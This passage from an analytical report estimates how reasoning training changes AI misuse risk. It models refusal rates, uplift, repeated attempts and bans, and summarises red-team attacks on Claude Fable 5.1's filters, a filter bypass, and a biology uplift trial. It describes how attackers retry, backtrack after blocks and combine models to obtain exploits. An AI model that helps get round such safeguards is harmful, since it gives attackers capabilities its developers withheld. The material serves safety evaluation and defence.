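| Before reasoning training | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| p rises from 1% to 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Uplift doubles | 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Both | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

When p rises, the number of people who obtain an answer increases 31-fold, from about 163 to 5,100. The number of extra completed tasks only triples, because most of the new answers go to people who can do little with them. A developer who tracked only the number of harmful answers would greatly overestimate the change in harm.

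Refusals hinder determined people more when a task requires several answers. Suppose a task needs ten answers, and a person makes 100 attempts at each. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting an answer, the person has about a 63% chance of getting any given answer, but only about a 1% chance of getting all ten. If each attempt has a 50% chance, the person is almost certain to get all ten. Serious harm often takes many steps. In its biological tests, Anthropic studies whether a model can help someone through a long process with many points of failure, instead of whether it answers a single question.

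### When attempts are not independent

The formula can overestimate the benefit of trying again. An average p of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of success, or that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, someone who repeats one request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled the same prompts repeatedly and found that real models are somewhere in between.

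It can also underestimate the benefit, because people learn from their failures. One of Anthropic's automated tests accounts for this by letting an attacking model make up to 400 calls to its target. The attacker learns which requests the safeguards blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, so its later attempts should be more likely to succeed than its first.

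Banning accounts limits the number of attempts, n. If a service bans people after five failed attempts, and each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, someone has a 4.9% chance of getting an answer before being banned, compared with 63.4% for someone who can try 100 times. At p = 50%, the chance of getting an answer before a ban is 96.9%. Bans therefore work well only if the model refuses most harmful requests, and they become less effective as it becomes more willing to answer. People can open new accounts, but this takes time and may require another phone number or payment card.

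A test of Claude Fable 5.1 shows how hard it is to estimate p from failures. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack the model's safeguards. The company sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and never got a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) from Fable 5.1 alone. If these had been 6,500 independent attempts, p would almost certainly be below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But many of the requests were steps in longer sessions on a limited set of tasks, so there were far fewer independent attempts and the upper limit on p is higher.

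In four sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well on their own. Still, an attacker can use several models, so one model's refusal rate doesn't determine the overall misuse risk.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

Few studies measure uplift directly, because researchers have to watch people attempt a task with and without a model. The largest laboratory trial of this kind in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

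The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. They had safety training, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The models were the most capable from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, without the usual safety classifiers, so the trial is closer to a test of how much the models' abilities help people than of how well safeguards prevent misuse.

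The main result was that 5.2% of people with language models (4 of 77) and 6.6% of those without (5 of 76) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

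Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

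In the risk model, uplift is the difference between success rates with and without AI help, not their ratio. If 5% of people would succeed without help, multiplying that rate by 1.4 gives 7%, an uplift of 2 percentage points. If 50% would succeed without help, the same ratio gives an uplift of 20 points. The same ratio can therefore mean little uplift for a beginner facing a very hard task and much more for someone who was already likely to succeed.

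The trial doesn't rule out uplift from the models. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped people make progress even when they didn't finish.

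The study does show a gap between benchmark scores and practical help. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, where the best models outperform experts. Yet participants struggled to get correct answers about assembling pieces of DNA, one of the core tasks, because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to models asked for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

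Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. Similarly, Anthropic reports that when its specialists tested Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. A rise in model ability may therefore help experts more than beginners, at least until models make so few errors that beginners no longer need to catch them.

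These results come from mid-2025 models, and later models are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. They provided a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

The most closely related newer evidence is an exercise that Anthropic reported in September. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models. The biologist was a specialist in plant diseases on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have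 completed the task without the model.

This suggests that Mythos 5.1 can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so the exercise has no comparison group, and the participants' opinion is a poor substitute for one. The participants also wrote plans without carrying them out, which is the stage where most of the beginners in the earlier trial failed.

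### Hosted, restricted and open models

The effect of reasoning training on misuse also depends on how people access the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so every request passes through the developer's safeguards. With restricted access, the developer hosts the model but lets only approved people use it. With open weights, users run the model themselves.

| Setting | Who can try | Main barriers to an answer | Can the developer tighten them later? |
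|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Trained refusals, filters and bans | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Restricted access | People the developer has approved | Approval, trained refusals and some filters | Yes, including by withdrawing access |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Trained refusals | Not for copies already downloaded |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate the first two settings because, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are one model under two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic, the cyber filter on Fable 5.1, the public version, has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's result together determine which ones are blocked. On most interfaces,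 Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the blocked requests.

With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against a simplified version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic doesn't publish separate results for Fable 5.1. Its filters consistently blocked the cyber tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. The ability is still in Fable's weights, but users normally can't reach it with undisguised requests. The evidence on people who try to get around the filter comes from tests by Trajectory Labs and others.

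Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer filters. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations had access at its release on 1 September. The restriction lowers N instead of a. It works only as well as the approval process does, since a dishonest employee at an approved organisation, or someone who stole an account there, would have access to most of the model's ability.

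OpenAI made a similar separation with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, it named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it planned to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The public version, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests. Measuring both what Astra can do and what the public can get from it would therefore take separate tests, one without safeguards and one of the public version.

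Open weights remove most of this control, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Only one person has to do this, since others can then download the changed copy. For a determined user, p is therefore close to 1, whatever it was at release. Reasoning training that makes an open model more willing adds little to the harm they can do, while training that makes it more able raises u for everyone who has a copy. Willingness still matters for people who use the original version. That may be most people, but those planning serious harm have the strongest reason to switch.

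A hosted model could also become an open one if someone stole its weights. Anthropic lists security against theft among its safeguards on the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

### Can one change make the other irrelevant?

A model's ability affects misuse risk even when the model refuses almost all harmful requests. It would make no difference if the model refused every one, but the chance of getting a harmful answer is never quite zero. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one answer, and better answers increase the harm from each success.

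Refusals can also fail suddenly. Someone may find a new jailbreak or steal the model's weights, or a developer may weaken refusals by accident, as happened with the fine-tuned models in Yong and Bach's study. The developer has much less time to respond if the model can already give capable harmful answers when this happens.

A model will also answer some requests that help attackers. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, because Anthropic considers this more useful to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can make the same request, and a more capable model will find more vulnerabilities for both. Refusing clearly harmful requests doesn't prevent this misuse, so a model's capability affects misuse risk even when its refusals work as intended.

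Refusals still help limit misuse of highly capable hosted models. A low probability of compliance (p) puts off people who ask only once, makes tasks with many steps much harder, and gives the developer time to notice and ban those who keep trying. Refusals matter little for highly capable models with open weights, because determined people will get their answers anyway.

When a model is more capable, each successful refusal also prevents more harm. If an answer adds 1 percentage point to a person's chance of causing some harm, withholding it prevents 0.01 cases on average. If reasoning training raises that increase to 10 points, withholding the answer prevents 0.1 cases. A developer that makes a hosted model more capable therefore has more reason to maintain its refusals.

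### Matching the remedy to the change

A remedy should target what reasoning training changed, whether that is the model's willingness to answer harmful requests or its ability to do so. Safety training can often reverse an increase in willingness with little data, as the repair with 50 examples showed. The same repair also restores refusals in a model that has become more able, but the model remains just as useful to anyone who gets past them.

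| Remedy | Acts on | Works for open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Willingness | Only until someone trains it away |
| Safety instructions added to every conversation | Willingness | No, because users can delete them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Access to answers | No, because users can leave them out |
| Bans and limits on use | Number of attempts | No |
| Approval of users | Number of people | No |
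| Removing dangerous knowledge | Ability | Partly, until someone restores it |
| Impairing the writing of harmful answers | Ability | Partly, until someone reverses it |

Filters can block harmful answers without changing how often the model itself refuses, so users may get such answers far less often than the model complies with harmful requests. A study should specify whether it tested the model alone or the whole service. Together, the model and its filters can be a strong defense. In one outside test of Fable 5.1's full safeguards, reported by Anthropic, an automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful topics and 100 topics with both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on none of the harmful topics and two of the others.

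Removing dangerous knowledge is one of the few remedies that still help after a model stops refusing harmful requests, so it is especially relevant to models with open weights. A developer can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge from the model later. Either approach could make the model less useful to students and researchers in that field. A model with a search tool may find the missing facts online, and reasoning training could make a model better at inferring them from its remaining knowledge.

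Impairing a model's ability to write harmful answers has less of that drawback because the knowledge remains available for other purposes, but a little fine-tuning can largely undo the impairment, as in the pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues. Reasoning training also improves general skill at planning and checking work, which neither remedy removes because legitimate users want it too.

### Harmless requests that safeguards block

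Safeguards on willingness and access inevitably block some harmless requests. Anthropic tested several models with and without the safety instructions it adds to conversations on claude.ai, its public website. The figures below are for single requests sent to the models without the filters. Each cell gives the rate without the instructions, then with them.

| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful response | Harmless requests refused |
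|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33%, then 0.47% | 0%, then 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06%, then 0.46% | 0.01%, then 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66%, then 1.46% | 0.09%, then 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33%, then 0.80% | 0.59%, then 1.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also made every model refuse more harmless requests. Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful responses than the less capable Opus 5, but Anthropic graded strictly. For example, many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but still included too much practical detail.

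Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates in the table, the instructions would reduce the number of harmful responses from about 53 to 5 and cause about 3,400 refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 70 for each harmful response prevented. That would be well worthwhile to withhold help with a weapon, but not to prevent a response that was only slightly too detailed about drug use.

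Filters add to these drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the models, said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the cyber filter to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who narrowly gets past it is likely to reach only something harmless. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

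Anthropic responded to the Amazon researchers' bypass with a new filter. It says the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says the weaker models could already do what the bypass had unlocked. If so, the extra interruptions for users did very little to limit attackers.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. The filters can also affect work unrelated to security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, puts the loss at 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes it to cyber safeguards acting on tasks with no cyber content. Wrongly blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though from a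 weaker model.
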